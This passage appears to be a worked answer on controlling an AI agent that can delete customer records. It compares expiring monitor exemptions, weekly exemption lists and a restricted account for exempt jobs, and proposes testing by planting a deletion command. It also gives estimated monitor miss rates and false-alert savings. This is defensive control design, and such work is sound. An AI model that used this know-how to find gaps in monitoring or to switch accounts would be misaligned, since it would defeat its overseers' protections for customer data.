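Making exemptions expire after 30 days would reduce the number of exempt jobs, but it would not stop a command from any job that is still exempt, so it would be a safeguard rather than a barrier. A weekly list of exemptions would also be a safeguard, because a manager could read it and do nothing.

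A better proposal is to run every exempt job from an account that cannot delete customer records. This would be a passive barrier, and the company could test it by planting a deletion command in an exempt job. The agent must have no way to switch to another account, and a job that needs permission to delete customer records should not be exempt. The account would block the two deletions from exempt jobs, and the monitor would miss 0.8 of the other eight on average. The company would miss fewer deletions than before it allowed exemptions, and would have 600 fewer false alerts a day.
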